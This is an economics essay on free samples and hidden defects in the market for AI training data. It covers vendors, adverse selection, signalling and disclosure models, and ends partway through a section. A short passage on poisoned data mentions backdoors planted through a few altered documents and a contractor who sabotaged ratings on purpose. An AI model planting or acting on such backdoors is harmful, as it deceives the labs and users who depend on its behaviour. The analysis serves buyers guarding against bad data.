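# Free Samples and Hidden Defects in the Market for AI Training Data

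## The market for training data and what its sellers know

Training data are the texts, images, recordings and worked tasks from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns. Developers gather much of this material from the public web. They also buy it, especially for post-training, the later stage in which a model already trained on a great deal of text learns from demonstrations, graded answers and practice tasks. Much as with a used car, the seller of a dataset may know of faults that the buyer cannot see.

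An obvious remedy is a free sample, a part of the dataset that the seller lets a buyer examine before deciding whether to purchase. A buyer might learn about the dataset from a sample in three ways. Giving data away may cost a bad seller more than a good one, in which case only good sellers will do it. The buyer may take the absence of a sample as a bad sign. Or the contents of the sample may be evidence about the rest of the dataset. All three depend on assumptions about sellers, so it helps to know who the sellers are.

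### Who sells, and to whom

For a long time, the training data trade meant labelling. Firms paid people to mark stop signs in photographs for self-driving cars, and later to pick the better of several answers from a chatbot. Scale AI and Surge AI are two of the best-known labelling firms. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, puts Surge's 2024 revenue at about $1.2 billion and Scale's valuation at more than $29 billion when Meta invested in 2025.

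Expert marketplaces recruit lawyers, doctors, programmers and other professionals to write tasks and the criteria for grading them. The San Francisco company Mercor is the best documented. 周 (2026) reports in *揭秘Mercor* that on some of its projects, one contractor writes a task and its grading criteria, and another approves the work or sends it back. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million of new funding at a valuation of $20 billion and said the company's network had more than five million experts. According to 周, only a little over 30,000 contractors were active in a given week in May 2026.

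Brokers and online marketplaces resell data that others have made. *A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models* (Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris, 2022) listed 2,015 providers on public marketplaces, though most of the products were marketing and financial data. In China, Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes middlemen who hold orders from large AI developers but cannot fill them.

Finally, licensors sell the right to use records that their ordinary business produced. Mercor's *Your enterprise data can advance frontier AI* invites companies to do this. 硅星人 reports that the Chinese vendor Humanlaya looks for the e-mails, chats and business records of bankrupt firms that had about a hundred employees at their peak.

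Most of these sellers are private companies, so the size of the whole trade has to be pieced together. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and paid about two thirds of it to contractors, according to 周. By August it was paying them more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Mercor and Surge alone bring the trade to billions of dollars a year. Estimates for China are hard to reconcile. Z Finance puts Chinese budgets for the most advanced data at one to two billion yuan. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites Forbes reporting that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year, or more than three billion yuan, with American labelling firms alone. The Forbes figure may cover a wider range of services, which would explain some of the gap.

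There are few large buyers. Companies that build general-purpose models supplied 91% of Mercor's revenue in that half-year, and such customers can leave quickly. Meta did so after a security breach at Mercor, as Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Such a vendor has a strong reason not to get caught selling bad data. But it also has to hire thousands of people at short notice when a lab asks for them, and it can hardly monitor them all.

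### How buyers try data first

Some sellers offer free samples. Mercor says on its customer page, *Off-the-shelf data*, that it provides samples of its ready-made datasets so that labs can evaluate them before buying. Deccan AI publishes small sets on its page *Expert Curated Data Samples*, including one with 15 items for evaluating video generators. A labelling firm on the marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a free trial of its services on the buyer's own files. An insider interviewed by Z Finance said that Chinese vendors with friends inside a lab hear early what it wants and send in samples before their rivals do.

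Buyers often check samples only by looking through the items or training a very small model on them, and the same batch can pass at one lab and fail at another. Some datasets are made to order, so there is nothing to sample yet. The buyer instead sees a trial batch, which is evidence of what the vendor can do while trying to win a contract, but other people may produce the rest of the data.

Some vendors run their own tests. Toloka's *Data your model hasn't seen* reports that an open model gained between 3.4 and 8.9 percentage points on three benchmarks after training on 1,540 of the company's workplace tasks. Such a result is better evidence than a vendor's description of its data, but Toloka chose the model, the tasks and the benchmarks.

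The harder checks tend to come after delivery. Z Finance reports that labs usually spot-check 3 to 5% of the data they receive. Some labs now also run ablations, in which they train a model with and without a vendor's data and compare the results. They blacklist vendors whose data doesn't improve the model.

Paid pilots are harder to document, and so are sandboxes, closed computing environments in which a buyer can test data without taking a copy. Both come up in *Is selling datasets way harder than building them?*, a discussion on the forum of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. A seller opens the discussion by complaining that a buyer who audits the whole dataset has more or less received it already. One reply recommends trying a paid pilot or a test that the seller runs for the buyer, but does not present either as common practice. The same contributor points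 to Snowflake, a platform for business data, which supports limited trials and advises sellers to give the sample the same columns as the full product and similar distributions.

That contributor found no public statistics on dataset sales, failed purchases or refunds at Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have counted how often sellers of training data offer free samples either, and the contracts between labs and vendors are mostly private. The available evidence consists of sellers' own pages, reporting that relies on unnamed insiders, and forum discussions. It is enough to establish that free samples exist, but not how common they are.

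### Four defects

*Noisy data* contain many random errors, such as wrong labels or imprecise measurements. 硅星人 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks for testing models, and that a check of 138 of the tasks found substantive problems in 82 of them (59.4%). Vendors sell training tasks built the same way, each with a checking program that decides whether the model has succeeded. Z Finance describes checkers so narrow that a correct solution scores zero, so a model trained with them is penalized for correct work.

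*Unrepresentative data* come from a different population or task than the one the buyer needs. The usual example, repeated in Mercor's *Why Is Training Data Important For AI Models?*, is the Gender Shades study of commercial face-recognition systems, which found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Mercor attributes this to training sets with too many lighter faces. In the present market, the more common complaint is about office work. *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, by seanzcai, says that vendors hire experts to invent tasks in artificial settings and then sell the result as a record of real work. He offers to appraise vendors' data, so he has a commercial interest in the complaint. It is still plausible, and the problem is hard for a buyer to spot because every item in such a dataset may be correct.

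*Contaminated data* contain material that should not be there, such as test questions or undisclosed machine-written answers. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some contractors hired to apply human judgement to the answers of OpenAI's model had been using AI to do the work. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor said that in a group of thousands there were "tons that have been caught", and another showed what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the people Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which says its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

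Contractors who submit machine-written answers are hard to catch. An internal document told reviewers not to use AI-detection tools because they "are not reliable". Reviewers instead had to look at repetitive wording, punctuation and suspiciously quick work, and judge the overall pattern. A vendor can therefore know that machine-written answers are getting into its data without knowing which ones they are. Cox's evidence comes from a handful of anonymous contractors and some documents, and it doesn't show how common the practice is. Even a full list of dismissals would include only the people who were caught.

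Other vendors know that their data is machine-written. A researcher cited by Z Finance says that small Chinese start-ups sell almost nothing else, and that someone at most glances over the data before it goes out. Some companies generate text in bulk with a foreign model, tidy up its reasoning and sell the result as advanced reasoning data.

*Poisoned data* are data that an attacker has altered so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. The more worrying kind plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and a very small number of altered documents can be enough to do this. The nearest thing to a documented case among data vendors is much cruder. A fourth contractor told Cox that they sometimes deliberately chose the worst answer to sabotage the training, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of others were rating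 prompts too.

### Why good sellers may leave

Suppose that half the datasets on the market are worth 100 to a buyer and half are worth 20, and that the buyer cannot tell which is which. A random dataset is worth 60 on average, so a careful buyer offers at most 60. A seller of good data who needs at least 70 leaves the market. Buyers realize that only bad datasets remain, so they offer 20. The good datasets go unsold, although any price between 70 and 100 would have left both sides better off.

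Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad offer an average price, which drives away sellers of good products. This process is called adverse selection. The economist George Akerlof made this argument about used cars in a 1970 paper named after "lemons", the American word for bad cars.

Whether good sellers stay in the market depends on the share of datasets that are good. If that share is *q*, the average value is 20 + 80*q*, which reaches the 70 that good sellers need when *q* is 62.5%. A sample can therefore be useful even if it doesn't fully separate good datasets from bad ones. Suppose that every good dataset passes a check, and so do 60% of bad ones. Out of 100 datasets, half of them good, 50 good and 30 bad ones pass. Good datasets then make up 62.5% of those that pass, so the buyer can just afford to pay 70, and a check that is poor by most standards brings the good sellers back.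 It also gives a bad seller a reason to work at passing, since a dataset that passes sells for 70 and one that fails sells for 20.

Someone who sells a dataset for 60 still has the dataset, unlike someone who sells a car. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) points out that data can be copied at almost no cost and used by many parties at once. If the dataset already exists and one sale doesn't hurt later ones, the seller of a good dataset should accept 60, or even 10. The figure of 70 therefore needs another explanation.

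A dataset's price depends partly on exclusivity. A Mercor executive told 硅星人 that vendors and labs design some datasets together for one lab's sole use, while others go to several customers. A vendor that sells a dataset exclusively can't sell it to anyone else, so the price has to cover those lost sales. Zhang and colleagues note that even without an exclusivity clause, data can lose value for one user when a competitor also has them, so each sale may lower what the next customer will pay.

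The rest of the answer is the cost of making the data. Suppose a dataset costs 210 to produce and has three likely buyers, so the seller needs 70 from each to break even. If they pay only 60 each, the seller will still accept the 180 for copies of the existing dataset but will not make another like it. Adverse selection therefore works with a delay, because good data stay on sale after sellers stop producing more. The delay is probably short in this trade. 硅星人 reports that a lab may buy 100,000 items and rework them into 300,000, after which the vendor can hardly sell that lab the same material again and has to move on to something new. A low price does much less to discourage the production of bad data, since a script can generate them for almost nothing and the seller can sell copies to several customers before any of them runs an ablation.

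The real market also differs from the example, in which a good dataset is worth 100 to everyone. A dataset that helps one lab may be useless to another whose model has already learned the same thing, and the seller may know less about this than the buyer does.

### What the seller knows and what it wants

In Akerlof's model, sellers know the quality of what they sell. In the data trade, only some sellers do, and a single order can involve both kinds. Z Finance relays the story of a Beijing lab that ordered 100,000 legal, medical and programming questions with answers, at 50 yuan each. The main contractor kept nearly 40% and passed the job on at 30 yuan an item. A second firm passed it on at 12 to 15 yuan, and the students who did the work received between 1.5 and 3 yuan. Because labs check only 3 to 5% of a delivery, such outsourcing firms polish the first 5% and fill in the rest with a script.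 Whoever runs the script knows what is wrong with the data, but the main contractor, two steps up, may know little more than the lab.

The usefulness of free samples depends heavily on whether the seller knows of the defect. A seller who knows can hide it by refusing to give a sample or by choosing the sample carefully. Because an unaware seller cannot deliberately hide the defect, its willingness to show data reveals only that it believes the data is good. The buyer has to look for defects in the items themselves.

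Sellers also differ in whether they want only the sale or also want to harm the buyer's model. The firm with the script only wants money. It would deliver good data if that paid better, and it stands to lose business if it is blacklisted. An attacker gains from what the model does after training, so it may willingly sell data for less than the data cost and give away many samples, all of them clean. Arguments based on what a bad seller can afford are therefore much weaker when the seller is an attacker who may accept a loss than when it is a cheat who wants a profit.

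The attacker can be someone other than the vendor. Cox's fourth contractor was one person among hundreds and worked for companies that presumably wanted honest ratings. A vendor like these would sell the altered answers, and offer samples of them, in good faith.

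## When giving samples away costs a bad seller more than a good one

A data vendor motivated only by profit will give data away only if it expects to recover the cost. If good vendors can expect this and bad ones cannot, a lab can infer from the giveaway alone that the vendor is good. Economists call such a giveaway a costly signal because it is profitable for a good seller but would not be for a bad one.

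The best-known version of the argument is about advertising. In the 1970s the economist Phillip Nelson noticed that many advertisements contain almost no information about the product, and suggested that buyers could learn something from the expense itself. Milgrom and Roberts turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (1984), which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 1986.

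In the model, one firm launches a new product. The firm knows the product's quality, defined as the probability that a buyer likes it, but buyers don't. The firm chooses an introductory price and how much to spend on advertising that neither describes the product nor makes anyone want it more. Buyers see the price and the spending and decide whether to try the product. Only those who like it might buy again in a second period.

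*A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice* (Erdem, Keane and Sun, 2008) explains that advertising is worth more to a high-quality firm because more of the first-time buyers it brings in come back. At some level of spending, only the high-quality firm can recover the money.

The signals in this model are price and advertising, but the argument doesn't depend on where the money goes, as long as buyers can see that the firm has given it up. A vendor that gives away data it could have sold has also visibly given up money. The main difference is that a lab can inspect a sample or train on it, while this kind of advertising is useless to buyers. It helps to ignore that difference at first and assume that the lab knows the sample's price but can't inspect or use it.

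### How much the giveaway has to cost

Let *B*<sub>G</sub> be how much more a good seller earns if the lab believes that its data are good instead of bad, and let *B*<sub>B</sub> be the same thing for a bad seller. A giveaway costs either seller *K*. Suppose the lab believes that sellers who make the giveaway are good and that all others are bad. Two conditions then have to hold:

- The good seller must find the giveaway worthwhile, so *B*<sub>G</sub> − *K* ≥ 0.
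- The bad seller must not, so *B*<sub>B</sub> − *K* ≤ 0.

Together they require *B*<sub>B</sub> ≤ *K* ≤ *B*<sub>G</sub>.

For example, suppose a lab places a first order only with a vendor it believes to be good, and this order earns any vendor a profit of 3. The lab places further orders, which earn the vendor another 7, only if the data turn out to be good. Being believed good is then worth 10 to a good vendor and 3 to a bad one. Giving away samples at a cost of 5 would leave a good vendor with 5 and a bad vendor with a loss of 2, so only the good vendor does it. This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which good and bad vendors act differently, so the buyer can tell them apart.

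The lab can tell a good vendor from a bad one if the giveaway costs between 3 and 10. Both vendors would make a giveaway that cost less than 3, so the lab would learn nothing, and neither would make one that cost more than 10. Within that range, a good vendor would like to spend as little as possible. The lab has no reason to insist on 8, because a cost slightly above 3 is enough to deter a bad vendor and leaves the good vendor with almost 7.

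The lab in this example always recognizes bad data after the first order, but real labs make mistakes. Suppose a lab reorders with probability *s*<sub>G</sub> after buying good data and *s*<sub>B</sub> after buying bad data. Being believed good is then worth 3 + 7*s*<sub>G</sub> to the good vendor and 3 + 7*s*<sub>B</sub> to the bad one. With probabilities of 80% and 30%, these come to 8.6 and 5.1. The giveaway now has to cost at least 5.1 to deter the bad vendor, so the good vendor keeps at most 3.5. In general, the good vendor keeps at most 7(*s*<sub>G</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>), which is zero if the lab can't tell good data from bad even after training on them.

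So far the giveaway has cost both vendors the same, and only their gains have differed. With real samples, the good vendor may lose more than the bad one. Suppose that a vendor who gives items to a lab can no longer sell them to anyone else, and that other buyers would have recognized what they were worth. If good items are worth five times as much as bad ones, a sample that costs the bad vendor 1 costs the good vendor 5. To deter the bad vendor, the sample has to cost it 3. The same size sample would cost the good vendor 15, which is more than the 10 it stands to gain, so no sample can separate the two.

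A sample can also cost the vendor money by lowering what the same lab will pay for the rest of the data. That loss depends on what the lab *believes* the sample is worth, so a bad vendor that passes for a good one loses as much as a good vendor does. Costly signalling with samples is therefore easiest when the main cost is a lower price from the same buyer, and hardest when it is a lost sale to another buyer.

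### When bad data are cheaper to make

In 1978 the economist Richard Schmalensee objected to Nelson's argument. Bad products are often cheaper to make, so a bad seller may earn more from a first sale than a good one does.

The objection applies very well to made-to-order training data. In the Beijing order described earlier, the lab paid 50 yuan an item. Suppose that honest expert work costs 40 yuan an item and that a script produces items for almost nothing. On a single order, the honest vendor earns 10 yuan an item and the cheat earns nearly 50. If a giveaway cost each of them 30 yuan for every item ordered, the honest vendor would lose 20 yuan an item while the cheat would still earn nearly 20, so a lab that took generosity as a good sign would hire the cheat.

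Repeat business can outweigh the cheat's lower costs, but there has to be a lot of it. If the lab never hires the cheat again but keeps placing orders of the same size with the honest vendor, the honest vendor's total profit matches the cheat's 50 yuan with the fifth order and passes it with the sixth. The objection is strong because honest vendors have thin margins. A vendor with a margin of 25 yuan would need only two orders to match the cheat.

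In Schmalensee's model, buyers respond to advertising even though worse products advertise more. Sensible buyers would eventually notice and stop responding. Likewise, if bad vendors gain more from a first sale, labs should end up ignoring free samples, which limits how long the wrong vendors benefit.

The firm in Milgrom and Roberts's model can also signal quality through its price. A high introductory price drives away some first-time buyers. Losing those sales hurts a firm less if its product is expensive to make, because it earns less on each sale. But the firm also loses those buyers' later purchases, which hurts a good firm more. When these two effects offset each other, price separates good firms from bad ones poorly, and a good firm may also spend money on uninformative advertising. If a good product costs no more to make than a bad one, a high price hurts the good firm more, so its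 best signal is a low introductory price with no wasteful advertising.

A dataset that already exists is close to this last case. Both vendors have already paid to produce their data, and another copy costs either of them almost nothing. Schmalensee's objection then barely applies, and a good vendor should make the first purchase cheap. A usable sample works much like a discount. When a single lab is considering a single order, a discount of 5 costs the vendor the same as a sample that lowers the price of the rest by 5.

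Evidence from consumer markets gives the theory only modest support. In the studies surveyed in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell 2007), the link between advertising and quality is generally weak, and it is stronger for established products than for new ones. If advertising served mainly to signal quality, the link should be stronger for new products, because buyers know least about them. The theory may still explain this pattern, since a good firm that signals with a high price may hold back ordinary, demand-raising advertising until buyers know the product. But the theory is then hard to test, because it fits either pattern.

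### Samples that replace part of the product

A sample of data can reduce a buyer's need for the product, unlike advertising or a sealed box. A lab that gets 10,000 items free may pay only for what the other 90,000 add.

Boom (2004), in *Download for Free*, built a model of digital goods around this effect. One firm sells a product that costs nothing to copy. Consumers differ in how much they care about quality, measured by a number *θ* spread evenly between 0 and 1. A consumer will pay up to *θq* for a product of quality *q*, but only up to *θ*(*q* − *s*) if the firm gives everyone a free version of quality *s*. When everyone knows the quality, the firm's best price is (*q* − *s*)/2 and its profit per consumer is (*q* − *s*)/4. A sample would only compete with the product and reduce this profit, so the firm doesn't offer one.

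Boom assumes that a fraction *λ* of consumers are experts who recognize quality at once. A bad seller that copies a good seller's price and sample fools everyone except these experts. Boom rejects repeat purchases as a way to punish bad sellers, because someone who owns a durable digital product has no need to buy it again.

A good seller in this model has to make copying unattractive. What it does depends on the number of experts:

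- If the share of experts is greater than the ratio of low to high quality, the good seller charges its normal price and gives no sample. Too many people would see through an imitator.
- With somewhat fewer experts, it charges more than its normal price and still gives no sample.
- With very few experts, it adds a free sample to the high price.

In Boom's result, samples always accompany an excessively high price and allow it to be a little lower. This works because a given sample removes a larger share of a bad product's value than of a good one's. If the good version is worth up to 100 and the bad one up to 50, a free version worth 20 reduces the good one's value by a fifth and the bad one's by two fifths. If a bad seller imitates the good one, an expert who sees what the imitator is selling becomes even less willing to pay for it.

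The share of experts above which good sellers offer no sample depends only on *r*, the ratio of low to high quality:

*λ̄* = *r*(1 − *r* − *r*²) / [(1 − *r*)(1 + *r*)²]

The threshold is one ninth, or about 11%, when low quality is half of high quality. It is highest when low quality is a third of high quality, at 5/32, or about 16%. If low quality is more than about 62% of high quality, the good seller never offers a sample, because the difference is too small to be worth signalling. By this result, samples are useful as a signal only in markets where very few buyers can judge the product.

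The derivation, however, has a flaw that affects the conclusion. A high price alone can separate good sellers from bad ones even when the formula calls for a sample. Suppose the good product is worth up to 100, the bad one is worth up to 50, and 10% of consumers are experts, which is a case where the formula calls for a sample. An honest bad seller charges 25, sells to half of all consumers and earns 12.5 per consumer. A good seller can charge 83 without giving a sample, sell to one consumer in six and earn 13.9. A bad seller who copies the price of 83 sells only to the 90% who are not experts and also earns 12.5, so it gains nothing by copying.

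An imitator who fools 90% of consumers earns at least 90% of what the good seller earns. The imitator's profit must not exceed 12.5, so the good seller cannot earn more than 13.9, even with a sample. Boom's formula gives the good seller a price of only 76 without a sample because it counts experts who refuse to buy as negative sales. If these refusals count as zero sales, the good seller earns the same with a suitable sample as without one, here and wherever else the formula calls for a sample. A good seller therefore needs a sample below the 11% threshold only if refusals count as negative sales. In the corrected version, a good seller may offer a sample along with a lower price, which is better for consumers, but has no reason of its own to prefer this.

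The role of the experts is the more useful part of the model for training data. Large labs are more like experts than ordinary software customers are, although labs, unlike Boom's experts, make mistakes. A vendor with many skilled customers can rely on its reputation among them to show that its data is good, but a vendor that sells to small companies through an open marketplace may have few such customers.

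### Selling data to a competitor

In *Data Evaluation* (*Management Science*), Zheng, Tian and Li study samples of data specifically. In their model, the buyer later competes with the seller in another market. For example, a clothing company may have sales records that help forecast demand. It can sell them to a rival, but better forecasts would make the rival a stronger competitor.

The records are worth more when demand varies more, because a forecast is worth little if demand hardly changes. The seller knows how variable demand is and the buyer doesn't, so a seller with low-value data would like the buyer to think its data are high-value. The bad seller in this model has perfectly accurate records of a market where demand hardly changes. It is closer to a vendor whose data contain nothing new for an AI model than to one whose data are wrong or contaminated.

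In one equilibrium, the good seller gives away a sample and the bad seller does not. The sample lowers the price of the remaining data by whatever the buyer thinks the sample is worth. To stop the bad seller from copying, the sample has to be large enough that the rest of the good seller's dataset sells for no more than the bad seller's whole dataset. If the good dataset is worth 100 to the buyer and the bad one 20, the good seller has to give away data worth 80 and sell the rest for 20.

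That leaves the good seller only as well off as if the buyer had taken it for a bad one. In the notation above, *B*<sub>G</sub> and *B*<sub>B</sub> are both 80, and the range of costs that separates the two sellers shrinks to a single point. The bad seller is also indifferent, so the equilibrium exists, but neither seller has a positive reason to play its part in it. This happens because the basic model has no repeat orders or experts, so being believed good is worth no more to a good seller than to a bad one.

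Zheng and colleagues compare this with another signal, in which the good seller gives no sample and sells only part of its data, while the bad seller sells everything. This works because the good seller loses more when a rival gets its data, so giving up part of the sale hurts it less. The figures in the table come from their formulas and the values in their graphs, where the variance of demand is twice as high for the good seller as for the bad one. Amounts are scaled so that a buyer who knew the quality of the data would pay 100 for the good dataset and 36 for the bad one. Total profit includes what the seller earns from its own product.

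| What the good seller does | Buyer pays | Good seller's total profit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sells everything to a buyer who believes the data are bad | 36 | 293 |
| Gives away 48% of the data and sells the rest | 36 | 293 |
| Gives no sample and sells only 19% of the data | 31 | 309 |
| Sells everything to a buyer who can't tell, when half of sellers are bad | 68 | 325 |

The sample has to contain almost half of the dataset, and the good seller gains nothing from it. The good seller does better by selling a small part, and better still if the buyer remains uncertain and pays an average price. This last outcome is a pooling equilibrium, in which good and bad sellers act alike. The bad seller prefers it too, since it receives 68 for data worth 36.

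*Data Evaluation* finds that both good and bad sellers may want the buyer to stay uncertain if bad sellers are rare enough. With the values in the table, a good seller whose alternative is to sell only part of its data prefers to go unrecognized as long as fewer than about 75% of sellers are bad. If its alternative is to give a sample, it prefers to go unrecognized whatever the share of bad sellers, because an average price is always better than the price of bad data. A seller that refuses to give samples could then still have good data.

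Unlike the good sellers in Akerlof's market, this seller can accept an average price, because it uses the data itself and doesn't need the sale to cover the cost of the data. A vendor that needs 70 to break even would not accept 68.

Marketplaces typically charge a commission on each sale, so they benefit when the buyer pays more. In the table, the buyer pays 36 when the good seller uses a sample and 31 when it sells only part of its data. If the good seller is going to signal in one of these ways, the marketplace would therefore prefer a sample, while the seller would prefer to sell only part of its data. Zheng and colleagues note that this fits practice on data platforms, which often encourage samples while sellers resist them. A marketplace's advice to offer samples is therefore weak evidence that they are good for sellers.

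The results also depend on what the two companies sell. If their products complement each other, as printers and ink do, the seller benefits when its buyer forecasts better. Selling only part of the data then no longer works as a signal. A sample can still work as one, but good and bad sellers both do better when the buyer can't tell them apart.

Most vendors of training data do not compete with the labs they supply. Mercor, for example, sells expert work, not a general-purpose chatbot. The model better fits licensors such as a publisher or software company whose records could help a lab build a product that takes away the seller's customers. Such a seller has an extra reason to withhold data, even when the data is good.

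### Whether the premises hold for training data

All three models assume that the seller knows how good its data are and that their quality is fixed before it sends the signal. They also assume that the buyer can see what the signal costs and knows roughly what each kind of seller stands to gain, and that sellers care only about profit. Milgrom and Roberts's model and Boom's model also require somebody to recognize bad quality, either after a purchase or before it.

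The first premise fails when a vendor doesn't know its data is defective, as may have been true of the main contractor in Beijing. Such a vendor expects repeat orders just as a vendor with good data does, so it will make the same giveaway, and the lab will wrongly conclude that the data is good. At most, a giveaway can show that a vendor is confident. That confidence is better evidence of quality if the vendor has trained a model on its own data and measured the result, as some do.

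The premise that quality is fixed is reasonable for a finished dataset, which the vendor can't easily make worse after handing over a sample. It often fails for data made to order. A capable vendor may give away an expensive sample, win the contract and then generate most of the order with a script. The sample accurately showed the vendor's ability, but the lab wanted to know how good the rest of the order would be.

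Repeat business can also help with this problem. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that a higher price can keep a seller honest, because a seller who cheats loses the profit on later sales. In the example with a price of 50 yuan and honest costs of 40, a vendor that switches to the script saves 40 yuan an item now and loses 10 yuan an item on every later order. It has a reason to stay honest only if it expects more than four later orders. At a price of 60 yuan, two later orders would match the saving. A lab that bargains hard over price may therefore make cheating more attractive, and a free sample at the start of the contract won't change that.

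A more serious problem is that a free sample costs a cheat too little. On an order of 100,000 items at 50 yuan each, a cheat with a script earns almost five million yuan. A free sample of 1,000 items has a list price of 50,000 yuan, about 1% of that, which wouldn't deter a cheat who thought it would help win the order. To work as a costly signal, the sample would have to cost the vendor about as much as a cheat earns from the first order, which would mean giving away nearly the whole order. Public samples of a dozen or so items are far too small to work this way, though their contents may still be useful.

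Labs also can't easily tell how much a free sample cost the vendor. A vendor might send the same sample to ten labs, or use leftovers from an old project that it couldn't have sold. Either file would look the same as one the vendor gave up a sale to provide. Billboard advertising has less of this problem because anyone can roughly guess what a billboard costs. A lab could ask for exclusive rights to the sample, which would make it more costly for the vendor to give away, but the lab would have to trust the vendor not to sell the items elsewhere.

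The premise about recognizing bad quality is more favourable to signalling. Because there are so few large labs, a well-known vendor has a lot to lose if one of them blacklists it. The threat is much weaker for a small company that can close and reopen under another name, or for a subcontractor whose name the lab never learns. It is also weaker when the defect is hard to detect in training, since the value of the signal depends on the difference between *s*<sub>G</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub>. A lab may quickly notice that a dataset is full of wrong answers, but a few leaked test questions may make a dataset look unusually good and lead the lab to order more.

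The last assumption about information is that the buyer knows roughly what sellers have to gain. A lab that receives a sample that cost the vendor 5 can conclude that the vendor is good only if it knows that a bad vendor would gain less than 5. Contracts in this market are mostly private, and production costs range from expert wages to the price of running a script, so a lab may badly misjudge that gain. But the lab decides on repeat orders itself, so it does know one important part of the gain. It could promise further orders to any vendor whose first batch improves its model. This would increase good vendors' gains much more than bad vendors', and so widen the range of giveaways that can separate them.

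Such a promise does nothing, however, to deter an attacker who needs only one sale.

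## When a buyer may read a missing sample as bad news

A lab can learn something from a costly giveaway because a bad vendor would lose money by copying it. A lab can also learn from a sample that costs the vendor nothing, as long as the vendor can withhold the sample but not fake it. Economists call such evidence a verifiable disclosure. A diamond's weight is one example, since anyone with a scale can check it. A vendor's claim to have the best data on the market does not qualify, because nobody can settle what "best" means.

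If good vendors can prove their quality for free, a lab can also learn something from the vendors that prove nothing.

### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) both show that under certain conditions every seller except the worst will disclose.

Suppose that datasets are worth 100, 28, 8 or 0 to a lab, and that the four kinds are equally common. Each vendor knows what its dataset is worth and can either prove it or stay silent. The lab pays whatever it expects a dataset to be worth. If every vendor stays silent, the lab pays the average, 34, so a vendor whose dataset is worth 100 does better by proving it. The lab then knows that a silent vendor's dataset is worth 28 at most, and it pays silent vendors only 12, the average of the three remaining values. A vendor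 whose dataset is worth 28 now does better by proving it too, and the same reasoning then applies to a vendor whose dataset is worth 8.

| Value of the datasets whose vendors are silent | What the lab pays a silent vendor | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---:|---|
| 100, 28, 8 or 0 | 34 | The vendor with 100 |
| 28, 8 or 0 | 12 | The vendor with 28 |
| 8 or 0 | 4 | The vendor with 8 |
| 0 | 0 | Nobody |

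This process is called unravelling. It doesn't have to happen in stages, because a vendor that can follow the reasoning will disclose at once. The result also doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Each silent vendor is paid the average value of all the silent vendors' datasets, so unless those datasets are all worth the same, the vendor with the best one is underpaid and has a reason to disclose.

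The same reasoning applies to vague statements. Grossman imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should expect exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. Likewise, if a seller of training data promises that at least 90% of the answers are correct, a lab should expect 90%.

In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of information about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman conceals is as unfavourable as it could be, so the salesman does best to conceal nothing. If the buyer can take in only a few of the pieces, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, as a vendor might when it picks its own sample.

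Unravelling works without the repeat orders or expert customers that costly signalling needs to make imitation unprofitable. In Grossman's model, the seller never expects to see the buyer again. The buyer needs no experience of which sellers disclose, because it can infer from the seller's motives what a silent seller must be hiding.

The buyer has to understand those motives. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition between sellers is not generally enough to protect a naive or poorly informed buyer, while a sophisticated, well-informed buyer may get all the relevant information without it.

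### Whether vendors and labs fit the argument

The argument assumes that a vendor knows how good its data are and that the lab knows the vendor knows. Showing the evidence must cost the vendor nothing, and the vendor must be unable to fake it. The lab must also be sceptical enough to assume the worst about a vendor that shows none.

A vendor can learn a good deal about a finished dataset by having experts recheck the answers, searching for copied test questions and training a small model on it. But the vendor may still not know what the dataset is worth to a particular lab. If it doesn't know what the lab needs, it can't tell which facts the lab would count as good news, so the lab can't infer much from the facts the vendor leaves out.

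The lab can check every item in a sample, so the vendor can't fake the items themselves. But the lab can't judge the rest of the dataset from them unless it knows how the vendor chose them. An outsourcing firm that polishes only the first 5% of an order could draw an excellent sample of real items from that 5%.

Vendors' test results raise a similar difficulty. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can verify even the salesman's claim to have reported everything. A lab usually can't verify this. A vendor might train ten models on its data and publish the one result that looks good, and the lab would have no way of knowing about the other nine. The lab can partly solve this by choosing the test. If it asks what share of the items overlap with a particular list of test questions, the vendor has to answer or visibly decline.

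This works only if the lab knows what to ask. Grossman raises the problem in a footnote about houses. A house can have so many defects that proving the absence of each one would be far more expensive than mentioning the few the seller knows about. He suggests that this is the best argument for laws that require sellers to disclose any important fact. A lab's contract could similarly require the vendor to report every defect it knows of. But Grossman also warns that sellers who fear lawsuits may disclose so much that buyers can't find the facts that matter. A vendor that fails to report a defect can also always claim that it didn't know about it.

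### When the vendor may not know

Company managers are often reluctant to publish earnings forecasts, even when publishing them wouldn't affect earnings. Dye (1985) studied this reluctance in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, which economists now cite for the idea that unravelling can stop if the audience isn't sure the silent party has any information to disclose.

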